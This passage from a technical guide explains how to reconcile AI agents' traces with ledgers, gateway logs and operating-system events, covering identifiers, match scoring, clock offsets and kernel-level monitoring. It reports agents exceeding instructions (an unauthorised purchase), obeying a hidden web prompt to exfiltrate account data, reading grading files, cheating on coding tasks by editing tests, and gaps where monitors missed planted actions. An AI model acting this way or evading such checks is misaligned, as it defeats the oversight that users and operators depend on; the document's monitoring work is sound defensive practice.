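3. Among the remaining entries, pair those whose business fields agree exactly: the payment reversed, the amount, the recipient, or a hash of the arguments. Accept a pair only if neither entry has another candidate.
4. Score the remaining pairs that fall within a time window by how alike they are. Accept the high scores, reject the low ones and hold the rest.
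5. Give the held pairs and the leftover entries to a person, who can read the case file.
6. Report how many pairs each step produced, and list the leftovers from each log separately, so that they don't cancel out.

The marking in step 1 can affect most of a log. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that pairs coding agents' session logs with gateway records. Over 93 days, the session logs listed 6,775 requests, of which 91 went through the gateway. The other 98.7% used a subscription login, which leaves no gateway record, so a comparison without the marking would have reported thousands of missing entries.

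In a separate trace of 60 requests, the gateway had sent every request to a different model from the one the agent asked for, so the two logs named different models. A rule that requires the same model name would reject all 60 pairs. The same happens if an agent refunds $250 instead of $25 and the rule requires equal amounts. The software reports two unmatched entries, and a reviewer has to work out that they are one refund with the wrong amount. Pairing by identifier avoids this because the software can match the entries first and then compare their amounts.

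### Creating the identifier and keeping it

A correlation identifier works best if software creates it when the user makes the request, as tianpan.co recommends, and every later system writes it into its own log. An identifier created only when a refund goes out can't link the refund to the conversation that led to it. The harness or gateway should attach the identifier, because a model can copy the wrong one into its calls. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proposes that the gateway create the identifier, tie it to a signed-in user, and label any call that arrives without one.

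Adding an identifier later can mean updating existing tools. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that ran identity checks on applicants for a credit product. The tool logs were good enough for debugging, but an auditor who started from an applicant's case number couldn't find the calls behind the decision. The team made the case number mandatory on every tool call and had to update tools built without it. Internal audit could then use the number to reconstruct the chain of calls for any case.

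Within one firm, services can pass a request's identifier to each other using a standard such as Trace Context, a set of web request headers published by the web standards body W3C. This helps only if every system on the route keeps the headers. New Relic, a monitoring company, warns that tracing tools typically drop headers they don't understand, and that many proxies and messaging systems drop proprietary ones.

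The identifier that links two logs is often lost when an action passes from one company to another. In tianpan.co's example of an emailed report, the vendor's software doesn't forward the caller's identifier, and the mail provider assigns a new message number. The firm can put its own identifier in a field that the counterparty stores, such as the notes on a Stripe refund, or save the counterparty's reference from the reply. Saving the reference fails when the reply is lost, which is when the firm most needs to find the entry.

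Logs can also identify the same person in different ways. Kovrr's *Closing the Gap* (2026) reports a test of five coding agents by a company that sells software for joining such records. Some of the agents logged a corporate email address, while GitHub's logged a scrambled pseudonym and Google's a computer username. A firm using GitHub's or Google's agent needs a table that matches these identifiers to staff names. If several agents share one service account, joining the logs produces a list of possible actors.

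### A shared reference proves no authority

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) proposes a task reference that travels with each request and appears in every company's record. The reference would be short-lived and contain no name or account number, because companies could otherwise use it to follow a person's activity.

In Luitel's example, a user asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer, the payment service and the agent's provider could all hold the same task reference, so their records would match even though the user never authorized the purchase. To check authorization, the reconciler needs a signed record that ties the reference to the limits the user approved.

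Session and trace identifiers have the same weakness. Mishra and Sharad describe five actions that one agent takes for one user, close together in time, in a document store and a chat service. Each action has its own trace. Grouping the actions by time gives one task, by tool two, and by trace five, and the logs are consistent with all three groupings. Mishra and Sharad prove that ordinary logs aren't enough to determine which grant of authority covered which action unless something recorded the link at the time. In two of their three simulated workflows, the actions under a single grant typically fell into 35 and 55 unconnected groups, respectively.

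### One entry against several

An agent may request 50 refunds in one tool call, and the ledger will then have 50 entries. In step 1, the reconciler should use the call's arguments to split it into 50 expected refunds and match each one against the ledger.

A single action can also appear as several entries in the outside log. If an agent requests a list of 450 orders and the service returns 100 at a time, the agent's trace may have one entry and the gateway log five. The reconciler groups the five before matching them and checks that no page is missing, since a missing page would mean the agent worked from an incomplete list.

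A single user request can also have several effects. "Cancel my order" might lead to a refund, an email and a stock change, each in a different service's log. All three have the same identifier, so the reconciler matches on both the identifier and the type of operation. If one request leads to two refunds, each also needs an item number. Ledger refunds of $10 and $15 might seem to make up one $25 entry in the trace. They should count as a match only if they reverse the same payment, because in a long ledger some combination of entries will add up to almost any amount.

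Each entry should belong to at most one match. Suppose the trace lists two $25 refunds of the same payment and the ledger lists one. If the software looks up each trace entry separately, both match the same ledger entry and the discrepancy goes unnoticed. To prevent this, the software marks the ledger entry as used after the first match, which leaves the second trace entry unmatched.

When each entry can be used only once, a bad pair can leave other entries unmatched. Suppose the trace lists refunds at 10:00:05 and 10:00:20, the ledger lists them at 10:00:18 and 10:00:31, and the window is 20 seconds. Taking the closest pair first joins 10:00:20 to 10:00:18. The other two entries are 26 seconds apart, outside the window, so the software reports a mismatch on each side. Pairing them in order gives gaps of 13 and 11 seconds and matches all four entries. The software should choose the set of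 pairs that fits best overall. If nothing else distinguishes the refunds, even that choice is a guess, and the software should report two refunds against two without specifying which matches which.

### Scoring a doubtful pair

Step 4 needs a score for pairs that agree on some fields and disagree on others. The usual method comes from Fellegi and Sunter (1969), in *Theory for Record Linkage*, who worked at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics on finding the same person in two files. It uses two probabilities for each field:

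- m is the probability that the field agrees when both entries describe the same action.
- u is the probability that it agrees when they describe different actions.

*The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the UK Ministry of Justice's record-matching software Splink, describes m as largely a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence. A field that agrees adds log₂(m/u) to the score. A field that disagrees adds log₂((1−m)/(1−u)), which is normally negative. The score starts at log₂(p/(1−p)), where p is the share of all possible pairs that are true matches. A total score of T means a match probability of 2ᵀ/(1+2ᵀ), so each extra point doubles the odds of a match.

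Suppose the agent issued 200 refunds of $25 over eight hours, and the trace has neither correlation identifiers nor payment references. The reconciler looks up the last four digits of each customer's card and compares every trace entry with every ledger entry. Of the 40,000 pairs, 200 are correct matches, so p is 1 in 200. The table below scores one pair using invented values of m and u.

| Field | Trace | Ledger | m | u | Weight |
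|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | | | | −7.64 |
| Amount | $25 | $25 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Last four card digits | 4417 | 4417 | 0.95 | 0.0001 | +13.21 |
| Time, within 30 seconds | 14:02:10 | 14:06:40 | 0.90 | 0.002 | −3.32 |
| Reason | Requested by customer | Duplicate | 0.90 | 0.60 | −2.00 |
| Total | | | | | +0.25 |

A total of 0.25 gives a match probability of about 54%, so a person reviews this pair. The customer may have had two refunds that day, or the provider may have recorded one refund late with a different reason. If the times had agreed, the total would have been 12.38 and the probability above 99.9%.

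Agreement on the amount adds nothing because every refund that day was $25. If the refund had been for $137.42, an amount shared by 2 in 1,000 other refunds, agreement would have added about 9 points and nearly settled whether the entries matched. Fellegi and Sunter similarly give agreement on a rare surname more weight than agreement on a common one.

The Fellegi-Sunter rule ranks pairs of entries by m/u, the probability of their pattern of agreement if they record the same event divided by its probability if they don't. Pairs above an upper threshold are links, pairs below a lower one are non-links, and a person checks those in between. "A Theory for Record Linkage" proved that, for any chosen limits on false links and false non-links, this ranking leaves the fewest pairs for a person to check. In practice people often set the thresholds by trial.

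*Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors*, a study of NHS hospital records, tested cut-offs of 10, 20 and 30, and settled on 21.5 after a manual review of the extra links.

The reconciler can estimate m by counting how often times and reasons agree among refunds already matched by identifier in step 2. *Probabilistic record linkage* (Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues, 2015) describes researchers doing the same with patients matched on a hospital or NHS number. If the year of birth disagrees in 5% of those pairs, m for that field is 0.95. This estimate may be too high for agents, because a refund that lost its identifier may have other bad fields too. If the starting score assumes that every entry left after step 3 has a match, every score will also be too high, because some of those entries have no partner.

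Adding the weights also assumes that fields agree or disagree independently. A customer's name and email address copied from the same case file will be right or wrong together, so counting both overstates the evidence. Fellegi and Sunter thought the method would still work despite this if the files held enough identifying information.

### Measuring false and missed matches

A false match pairs entries for two different actions and can hide an error. Suppose the agent's trace lists a $25 refund that never went out, and a minute later an employee refunds $25 to someone else. A rule based on amount and time pairs the two entries, so nobody investigates the missing refund.

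A missed match, by contrast, produces a false mismatch where nothing went wrong. If a firm's agent issues 10,000 refunds a month and the software misses 2% of the matches, reviewers get 400 unmatched entries, one in each log for each of 200 correct refunds. Checking them at three minutes a refund takes ten hours, and a reviewer who has just closed a hundred harmless mismatches may close a real one by mistake.

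Exact matching rules usually produce few false matches but more missed ones, according to *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research*. Keeping false matches low depends on having distinctive fields. On a day when every refund is $25, an exact match on amount and date does little to identify the right refund.

The match scores don't reliably give the error rate either. In *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review*, Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues (2026) tested a matching model on 50,000 records whose true matches they knew. In one group of pairs, the model's average match probability was 2%, but 71% of the pairs were true matches. A person therefore has to check a sample from each kind of result, as in this invented month of 10,000 trace entries.

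| Result | Entries | Checked by hand | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched by identifier or exact fields | 8,000 | 200 | 0 | 0 false matches |
| Matched by score | 1,500 | 300 | 12 | 60 false matches |
| Unmatched | 500 | 100 | 30 had a partner | 150 missed matches |

The false-match rate is 60 out of 9,500 accepted pairs, or 0.6%. If those 60 entries had no true partner elsewhere, the missed-match rate is 150 out of 9,590 true pairs, or 1.6%. Pooling the checked matches would give 12 errors in 500, or 2.4%, which is too high because doubtful matches are overrepresented in the sample. Although 200 checks found no errors among the 8,000, the true rate there could still be about 1.5%, or 120 false matches.

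Lam and colleagues give a formula for the number of pairs to check in each group:

n = z²p(1−p)N ÷ (z²p(1−p) + w²(N−1))

N is the size of the group, p is the expected rate, w is the acceptable margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With an expected rate of 5% and a margin of two percentage points, a group of 10,000 needs 437 checks. A group of 200 needs 140, so a firm checking a single day with few refunds might as well check them all.

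Checking fewer pairs reduces accuracy most for pairs with middling scores. When Lam and colleagues reduced checking from 23% of pairs to 7%, the average error in the estimated match rate for one middle group rose from 11 to 23 percentage points, while the errors for the three highest-scoring groups stayed within about one point. They assumed that reviewers make no mistakes, though they expect real reviewers to make more mistakes on ambiguous pairs. Having two people independently check some of the same pairs would show how often they disagree.

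Large-scale matching by hand has been slow and error-prone. Eustat's *Record Linkage*, seminar slides from the Basque statistics office, describes one exercise done entirely by hand that took 3,000 clerks six months and had a false-match rate of 5%. In 1990, when computers made 75% of the matches, 200 clerks finished in six weeks with a false-match rate of 0.2%.

A firm can also use decoys to test its matching software for false matches. *False Discovery estimation in Record Linkage* (2025) adds synthetic records to the data and uses the links made to them to estimate what share of links are false. For example, the firm could add invented refunds to a copy of its trace and count how many the software pairs with real ledger entries. Decoys don't measure missed matches, so a person still has to search the ledger for the partners of unmatched entries.

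## Putting records from different clocks in order

A matching window of 20 or 30 seconds only works if the two logs' clocks roughly agree. Each machine stamps entries from its own clock, so if you merge the agent's trace, the gateway's log and the provider's ledger and sort the entries by time, a reply may appear before its request. The logs may also round times differently, record different moments of the same action, or arrive late.

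### Why sorting by time fails

The offset between two clocks is the difference between their readings at a given moment, and drift is the rate at which the offset changes. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) gives the rate error of a typical crystal-controlled clock as no more than one part in a million, or about 0.09 seconds a day. Some clocks drift faster. *NTPv4 Specification* (Mills, 2010), the standard for setting computer clocks over a network, includes an example of two clocks drifting apart by 100 parts per million, which is 6.4 milliseconds in 64 seconds, or 8.6 seconds a day if uncorrected.

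*Time, Causality, and Observability Failures in Distributed AI Inference Systems* (2026) describes a test that shifted the timestamps at one stage of a system that runs an AI model. The system kept working normally, but shifts of only a few milliseconds made the log record messages as arriving before they were sent. This contradiction appears only when the sender's clock runs ahead of the receiver's. If the sender's clock runs behind, the message just seems to have taken longer, so a log without contradictions can still have wrong timestamps.

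Differences in precision can also put records in the wrong order. Stripe records the time of a refund to the second, while a harness may log milliseconds. If the agent sends a request at 14:02:10.900 and Stripe creates the refund within the same second, Stripe records it at 14:02:10, so the refund sorts before the request.

The time in a log entry may also be when the entry was stored, not when the event occurred. OpenTelemetry's *Logs Data Model*, part of a widely used open standard for software logs, has one field for when an event occurred, by the clock at its source, and another for when the collecting software observed it. The event time is optional, and OpenTelemetry recommends using the observed time when it is missing. Google Cloud's *OTLP log record to log entry mapping* adds a third option, the time its logging service received the entry, so a single column can mix all three. Google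 Cloud also records the time of receipt in a separate field. If the two fields match, the entry's time may be the time of receipt.

Even when two records both give event times, those times can refer to different moments of the same action. CloudTrail, the audit log for Amazon Web Services (AWS), records when a request was completed, according to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*. If a harness logs the start of a 40-second call, the two timestamps will be 40 seconds apart even if the clocks agree perfectly.

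The storage time still shows the latest an event could have happened, because the event must come before any stored record of it. When an outside party runs the log, the storage time also helps against backdating. Figuera points out that a service can falsify its own timestamp but not the time at which a public log recorded the entry.

### Logs that arrive late

An entry can have the right time but arrive after the reconciler has looked for it. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average delivery time of about five minutes after a call but doesn't guarantee it. If a customer has misconfigured the storage location, AWS keeps trying to deliver the files for 30 days. Entries also appear in the log files in no specific order, according to AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events*.

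In *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, Cox (2023) measured CloudTrail's delay over a week in the accounts of Tracebit, a security company. The average was about two and a half minutes, and 99% of entries arrived within slightly more than five minutes. Fewer than 1 in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes, but the slowest took over 16 hours, and Cox found nothing unusual about the events that took hours. In a region with little activity, nearly every entry took five minutes, which Cox attributes to CloudTrail collecting events for five minutes and then writing them out together. Other firms' delays may differ.

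AWS may also add to an entry after delivering it. The addendum field gives the reason, such as a delivery delay, an outage or a wrong value in the original. If a value was wrong, the field also includes the original event's identifier, so a reconciler can treat the addendum as a correcting entry.

### Estimating the offset from one call

The reconciler can estimate the offset between two clocks from a call that appears in both logs. A call through a gateway can produce four timestamps, two from each clock.

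| Moment | Clock | Symbol | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness sends the request | Agent's | t0 | 0.000 s |
| Gateway receives it | Gateway's | t1 | 2.340 s |
| Gateway sends the reply | Gateway's | t2 | 2.540 s |
| Harness receives the reply | Agent's | t3 | 0.400 s |

Let θ be how far the gateway's clock is ahead of the agent's, a the request's travel time and b the reply's.

1. The request arrived a seconds after t0, when the gateway's clock read t1 = t0 + a + θ. So t1 − t0 = θ + a.
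2. The reply left b seconds before t3, when the gateway's clock read t2 = t3 − b + θ. So t2 − t3 = θ − b.
3. Adding the two and halving gives ((t1 − t0) + (t2 − t3)) / 2 = θ + (a − b) / 2.

The left side of step 3 is the estimated offset. Its error is (a − b) / 2, which is zero if both journeys took the same time. The logs don't show a and b separately, but we can use them to calculate the sum, (t3 − t0) − (t2 − t1), which is the length of the whole call minus the time the gateway spent on it. Since neither journey time can be negative, the error can't exceed half the sum. Mills gives the same formulas for the offset and the delay.

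In the example, t1 − t0 is 2.340 and t2 − t3 is 2.140, so the estimated offset is 2.240 seconds. The two journeys together took 0.400 − 0.200 = 0.200 seconds, so the error is at most 0.100 seconds and the true offset is between 2.140 and 2.340.

A second call can narrow the range. If it puts the offset between 2.200 and 2.420 seconds, only 2.200 to 2.340 fits both calls. If the two ranges don't overlap, one of the clocks drifted or was reset between the calls. The reconciler should use calls close in time to the disputed event, because a drift of 100 parts per million moves the offset by 2.9 seconds over eight hours.

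The error limit holds only if the entries record the actual times of sending and receiving. If a harness logs t0 when the model requests a call, and a person then takes a minute to approve it, that minute counts as travel time and adds 30 seconds to the possible error. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can record the wait for permission separately from the tool's execution, and the start of execution is the better t0.

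Many ledgers record only one time per action. If the provider assigned the refund the time T during the call, the offset is between T − t3 and T − t0. The possible error is then half the length of the whole call, or 0.200 seconds in the example, plus any rounding in the ledger.

### The order that cause and effect can prove

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running agents, treats a timestamp t as a range from t − ε to t + ε, where ε is the possible error. One event happened before another if its range ends before the other's begins. If the ranges overlap, the order has to come from other evidence, such as a message sent between the systems.

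Lamport worked out what messages can prove. An event a happened before an event b if one of three rules applies:

1. Both took place in the same process, meaning one sequence of steps, and a came first.
2. a is the sending of a message and b is the receipt of that message.
3. a happened before some other event, which happened before b.

If neither event happened before the other under these rules, Lamport calls them concurrent, meaning neither could have affected the other, though they may have taken place at different times.

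Suppose the agent requests a refund, waits for the provider's reply and then emails the customer. The provider issued the refund before replying, the harness received the reply before sending the email, and the mail server could accept the email only after that. The refund therefore came first, even if the mail server's timestamp is earlier than the provider's. If the call times out without a reply, this reasoning fails because the provider may carry out the refund long afterwards.

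If the harness instead sends the refund and the email in parallel, both come after the model's request, but that doesn't establish which of them came first. Unless their clock ranges are clearly apart, the reconciler should record the order as unknown. A merged log will still list one above the other, but that order reflects only how the software sorted them.

The first rule also doesn't always apply within a single log from a large service. AWS takes each CloudTrail time from the machine that handled the request, so the times of two entries in the same log can come from different clocks.

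### Sequence numbers and parent links

Lamport's paper also describes a logical clock, a counter that software can use instead of the time. Each process raises its counter between events and attaches the number to every message. The receiver then sets its own counter higher than that number. If event a happened before event b, a has the lower number, but a lower number doesn't prove that an event came first. Two parallel calls might have the numbers 7 and 9 even though neither affected the other.

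Agent logs more often contain a simple count of events in one process. Claude Code starts its count at 0 whenever the program starts. A resumed session keeps its identifier but takes its numbers from the new process, so a later event can have the same number as an earlier one, or a lower number. Cowork, another Anthropic agent, has the same problem after a session sits idle or the app restarts, according to Anthropic's instructions. For both products, Anthropic advises sorting by timestamp and using the sequence number only to order events with the same timestamp. This works unless someone sets the machine's clock back during a session, in which case the sequence numbers are more reliable within each run of the program.

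Tracing tools can also help put records in order. They record each operation as a span, with a start and an end, and each span can include the identifier of its parent, the operation that led to it. In Claude Code, the user's prompt is the parent of the resulting tool calls. A parent link shows that the prompt came before the call, but it doesn't give an order for two calls with the same parent. It also doesn't show that those calls ran close together, because a call that Claude Code defers and runs in a resumed session still appears under the original prompt.

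### Setting the window and the cut-off

With an estimated offset, the reconciler can calculate the matching window. The service must have handled a call between the moment the harness sent it and the moment the harness received the reply, so the window on the service's clock runs from

t0 + offset − error to t3 + offset + error.

If the harness sent a call at 50.000 seconds and received the reply at 50.400, an offset of 2.240 and an error of 0.100 give a window from 52.140 to 52.740. If the service logs whole seconds, the lower limit rounds down to 52. A call without a reply has no t3, so the end of its window can't be calculated.

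This window is 0.6 seconds wide, a hundredth of the 60-second window (30 seconds either way) in the earlier scoring example. A coincidental match is therefore about 100 times less likely, and agreement on time adds about 6.6 more points, provided that the narrower window still catches as many true matches. The offset also helps pair the two refunds that the trace listed at 10:00:05 and 10:00:20 and the ledger at 10:00:18 and 10:00:31. If other calls show that the ledger's clock is 12 seconds ahead, subtracting 12 seconds from each ledger time puts it within a second of one trace entry.

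The cut-off needs a single clock and time zone. If the claim covers 6 March by the provider's clock, the reconciler converts the trace's timestamps to that clock before deciding which day a refund belongs to. Suppose the provider's clock is 2.240 seconds ahead of the trace's, with an error of up to 0.100 seconds. The trace dates all three of these refunds to 6 March.

| Sent and answered, agent's clock | Possible time on the provider's clock | Day |
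|---|---|---|
| 23:59:57.000 to 23:59:57.400 | 23:59:59.140 to 23:59:59.740 | 6 March |
| 23:59:57.600 to 23:59:58.000 | 23:59:59.740 to 00:00:00.340 | Either |
| 23:59:58.500 to 23:59:58.900 | 00:00:00.640 to 00:00:01.240 | 7 March |

To avoid false mismatches, the reconciler should download extra records from both sides of midnight, match the entries, and then assign each pair to a day by the ledger's time. The next day's reconciliation has to leave out pairs already counted. Time zones matter far more than clock error here, since midnight in New York on 6 March comes five hours after midnight in London.

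The reconciler also has to decide how long to wait after the cut-off before comparing the logs. If delays were independent and followed Tracebit's figures, a daily log of 200 actions would still be missing an entry after ten minutes on fewer than one day in 15. But an outage would delay many entries at once, so the average is a poor guide to bad days. A sensible routine is to compare the logs after an hour, mark the unmatched entries as provisional, and compare them again after a full day, which would have caught even the slowest entry Cox found. Both runs should select entries by event time, because a script that reads the files delivered that day will put late entries in the wrong period.

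### Did the approval come before the refund?

Suppose a firm's policy requires a person to approve any refund over $500 before the agent sends it. In the trace, the harness sent a $600 refund at 14:05:01.000. The approval system, which uses the gateway's clock, recorded a manager's approval at 14:05:02.900. Sorted by timestamp, the approval comes 1.9 seconds after the refund, so the agent appears to have broken the policy.

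On the gateway's clock, the harness sent the refund between 14:05:03.140 and 14:05:03.340, at least 0.240 seconds after the approval. This result depends on when the approval system recorded the approval.

| Approval recorded | Order by raw timestamps | Order after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05:02.900 | After the refund | Before the refund |
| 14:05:03.200 | After the refund | Unknown |
| 14:05:03.600 | After the refund | After the refund |

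When clock times leave the order unknown, a message can settle it. If the approval system creates a new, unpredictable reference at the moment of approval, and the gateway finds that reference in the refund request, the approval must have come before the request. An identifier that existed before the approval doesn't prove this. Claude Code uses the same identifier in its records of a permission decision and the tool's result, which shows that they concern the same call but not which came first. The records' sequence numbers show the order if both come from the same run of the program, but this relies on trusting the harness's own records.

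Even a correct clock order doesn't show that the agent waited for approval. Suppose the manager approved the refund at 14:05:02.900, and the harness sent it after that but before the approval reached the harness at 14:05:04. The approval and the sending are concurrent in Lamport's sense, and the agent would have sent the refund even if the manager had refused. If a policy requires the agent to wait for approval, showing that the agent followed it takes evidence that the approval reached the harness before the refund was sent.

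Approvals given outside the system leave no such evidence. In one of Lamport's examples, a person enters a request on one computer and then phones a friend, who enters another request elsewhere. The system may put the friend's request first because it has no record of the call. Likewise, if a manager approves the refund by phone at 14:04 and clicks the button at 14:06, the records show an approval after the refund. In Lamport's remedy, the first person gives the friend the timestamp of their request, so the friend can ask for a later one. For the refund, the manager can click the button first and give the agent the approval system's reference.

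## Matching tool calls to operating-system events

A refund in the trace matches one entry, or at most a few, in the provider's ledger. When an agent works on a computer's own files, the closest equivalent to a ledger is the operating system's record of program starts, file operations and network connections. One line of the trace may correspond to hundreds of those events. For example, "Run the tests" can start dozens of programs, each opening files that appear in neither the model's output nor the user's messages.

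The problem is common because Claude and Codex run commands more often than they use any other tool, according to *TraceLab* (2026). People who watched the session can't supply the missing information from memory either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents misusing files, found that neither users nor agents could reliably recognise what a tool call had done to the files.

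### How AgentSight joins the two records

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that records both levels from outside the agent. The tool uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel (the core of the operating system) whenever a chosen event occurs.

1. **Model traffic.** Agents encrypt their messages to the model, so a network recorder can't read them. AgentSight attaches probes to the encryption library and copies each message just before encryption or just after decryption. This captures the model's request for a tool call without relying on the harness's log.
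2. **Descent.** When one program starts another, the kernel knows which is the parent. AgentSight builds a family tree from the agent's process and discards events from processes outside it.
3. **Joining.** AgentSight links events to a model reply by descent, by time (within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply) and by content, such as a filename in the reply that reappears when a program opens a file.
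4. **Interpretation.** Another language model reads the joined record and reports anything suspicious.

Process ancestry, timing and content each fail in different cases. Every command descends from the same harness, so sharing that ancestor doesn't identify the call. Timing works for short calls, and *TraceLab* found that 70% of Claude's calls took under a second. But 4.9% took more than a minute, and a file that a test suite writes 40 seconds into its run falls far outside the time window. Matching by content fails when a filename appears only inside a script that the call runs.

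Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks with and without AgentSight, which added 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4% to the running time. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, repeated the comparison on similar tasks with a newer Claude Code and got 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%. Both sets average 2.9%, but the tasks rank differently by overhead, which is unsurprising with only three or five runs of each.

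In one case study, a project's instructions sent a coding agent to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent then read the machine's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and a second model flagged the attack. AgentSight also diagnosed an agent that kept repeating a failing web search, and showed six coding agents delaying each other by locking files. None of these tests measured how often AgentSight linked an event to the wrong reply.

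It also matters where an AgentSight report gets its data. According to the documentation for the current version, eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*, the probes need administrator rights and can't read the model traffic of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. For Cursor, the tool reads the editor's own session files instead. Those files come from the agent's side, so matching them against the agent's trace would not be an independent check.

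### What AgentSpy found

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent in a fresh virtual machine and logs the system calls (requests to the kernel) and network traffic of the agent and every program it starts. Fixed rules turn the log into a list of commands, files and hosts, with counts, so the same log always produces the same list. The list covers a whole run, so it doesn't match events to individual tool calls, but it shows how much an agent's trace can leave out. In one run, the agent looked up seven titles in Crossref, a database of scholarly publications, using a few lines of code that appear as one action in the trace and 35 connections in the system log.

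Bühler and colleagues had three models attempt 77 tasks, three times each. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed the task's tests. Two of the researchers read the lists for those 88 and marked 16 (18.2%) for activity unrelated to the task. This included contacting services the task didn't call for and, in six cases, reading the files used for grading. In 15 (17.0%), the agent reached the result without some or all of the guidance supplied with the task. Whether activity is unrelated is a judgement, though the two readers disagreed on only two of the 88.

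They also planted a harmful script in the guidance. The agent carried out the harmful action in 18 of 25 runs, and AgentSpy's security rules flagged 14 of those. The rules raised no false alerts in the other runs or in 25 runs without the planted instruction. In all four misses, the script added a malicious address to a code repository's settings. The agent was allowed to write in that folder, so no rule matched. A list of forbidden actions will always have such gaps. This is a reason to list the expected effects instead and investigate everything else.

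The monitoring caused no significant slowdown in 12 comparisons, although with ten runs on each side the test could detect only large effects.

### From thousands of events to one unit per call

1. Decide which kinds of event count. Program starts and exits, file changes, and connections are the minimum. AgentSpy's summary keeps program starts, file opens and connections, but a reconciler checking "tidy the folder" also needs renames and deletions. Opening a file for writing doesn't prove that its contents changed. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, count a write only if it succeeded and moved some data.
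2. Keep only events from processes that descend from the harness.
3. Group the events by tool call. A shell command usually starts a new process directly under the harness, so the unit is that process and all its descendants. If the harness reuses one shell, an identifier can separate the commands. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can pass its trace identifier to every shell command as an environment variable, a setting that child programs normally inherit. A recorder that saves those variables can tie each program to its call. When the harness edits a file itself, no new process starts, so the reconciler matches by path and time.
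4. Write down the effects each call should have before looking at the events.
5. Compare in both directions. Look for each call's expected effects in the events, then look for a call that explains each event.

An event with no matching call may only mean that the harness lost the call's log entry. By default, Claude Code drops its telemetry without an error message if the collecting server is unreachable.

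| Tool call | Must appear | May appear | Needs explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | The harness opens that file | | Any change to a file |
| Edit a file | A change to that file | A temporary copy | A change to any other file |
| Run the tests | The test program starts, and its exit code matches the trace | Writes to a cache folder | Changes to the tests, outside connections |

The lists should specify permitted places rather than exact events, because an agent rarely does the same job the same way twice. Bühler and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.60 between runs of the same task by one model, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means the same resources in the same proportions. The lists can start from tool documentation. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) cites a method, Contract2Tool, that also infers a tool's effects from records made before and after it runs.

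A list can also be too coarse. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that refuses a shell command unless the model gives a reason and declares one of seven purposes, such as collecting information or changing the project. The harness then compares the files before and after. In tests on coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, 49 runs cheated, and the file comparison contradicted the declared purpose in only 3 of them. Most of the cheating used the file-editing tool, for which the harness assigns the purpose itself and always counts an edit as an expected change. A list that named the files each edit should touch would have caught changes to the tests, but not a cheat written into the file the agent was supposed to edit.

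### One command, three files and a connection

Suppose a user, Ana, asks an agent to tidy a folder called reports. The trace shows one shell command, "python3 tidy.py", sent at 10:15:02.100, with exit code 0 and the output "Done". The reconciler predicts that the script will start, change something in reports and exit with code 0. The script may also write temporary files.

During the call, the recorder logs 1,900 events on the whole machine. Of these, 640 come from processes descended from the harness, mostly Python reading its own library files. The reconciler keeps only program starts and exits, file changes, and connections, which leaves seven events.

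| Time | Process | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:15:02.112 | 4210, child of the harness | Shell starts with the traced command | Matches the call |
| 10:15:02.130 | 4211, child of 4210 | Python starts tidy.py | Expected |
| 10:15:02.410 | 4211 | Writes reports/summary.csv | Expected |
| 10:15:02.455 | 4211 | Writes reports/index.csv | Expected |
| 10:15:02.470 | 4211 | Writes Ana's login file | Unexplained |
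| 10:15:02.900 | 4211 | Connects to an outside address | Unexplained |
| 10:15:03.390 | 4210 | Exits with code 0 | Matches the call |

Checking each entry in the trace against the events finds no discrepancy, because the command ran, it changed the folder and the exit codes agree. Only checking each event against the trace reveals the connection and the login file, whose commands run whenever Ana logs in.

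The reconciler should now read tidy.py, after confirming that it hasn't changed since the run. The connection event gives a numeric address, so finding the host's name takes a network log like the one AgentSpy keeps. The connection came after the writes, so the script could have sent the new files out, but a harmless check for software updates would leave the same event. Until someone establishes which happened, the call counts as matched, with two unexplained effects.

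### Work that leaves the process tree

**Background work.** A program can keep running after its tool call returns, so the reconciler should close the unit only when the last descendant process exits. The agent's report that it stopped the program isn't enough, because the program may still be running. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents and found that a background task's identifier refers to a wrapper around the program, so stopping the task can leave the program running. The reconciler also has to trace descent using the parent each process had when it started, because Linux assigns a new parent to a process whose original parent exits.

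When an agent schedules a job, the system's scheduler starts it later, so neither process ancestry nor a time window links the job to the agent. Bao and colleagues solve this by labelling the files an agent writes and passing the label to any process that opens them. In their test, an agent installed an hourly job that opened a connection for an attacker, and the labels linked the connection to the original request. Cui and colleagues use similar labels. In their test, an unrelated program read a file that the agent's script had written and renamed. The application's own trace did not connect that read to the agent, but the labels did in all 30 runs of each configuration.

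Labels can also link unrelated events to the agent. A backup program that reads every file would pick up the agent's label unless someone excluded it, and Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often their links are wrong. A simpler safeguard is to treat any change to a schedule or login file, such as Ana's login file, as an open item and close it only after checking what the file later ran.

When an agent runs a command on another computer, the local record shows only a program start and a connection, so the other computer needs its own recorder. The harness should also write the correlation identifier into the command itself, since remote logins don't normally pass on environment variables.

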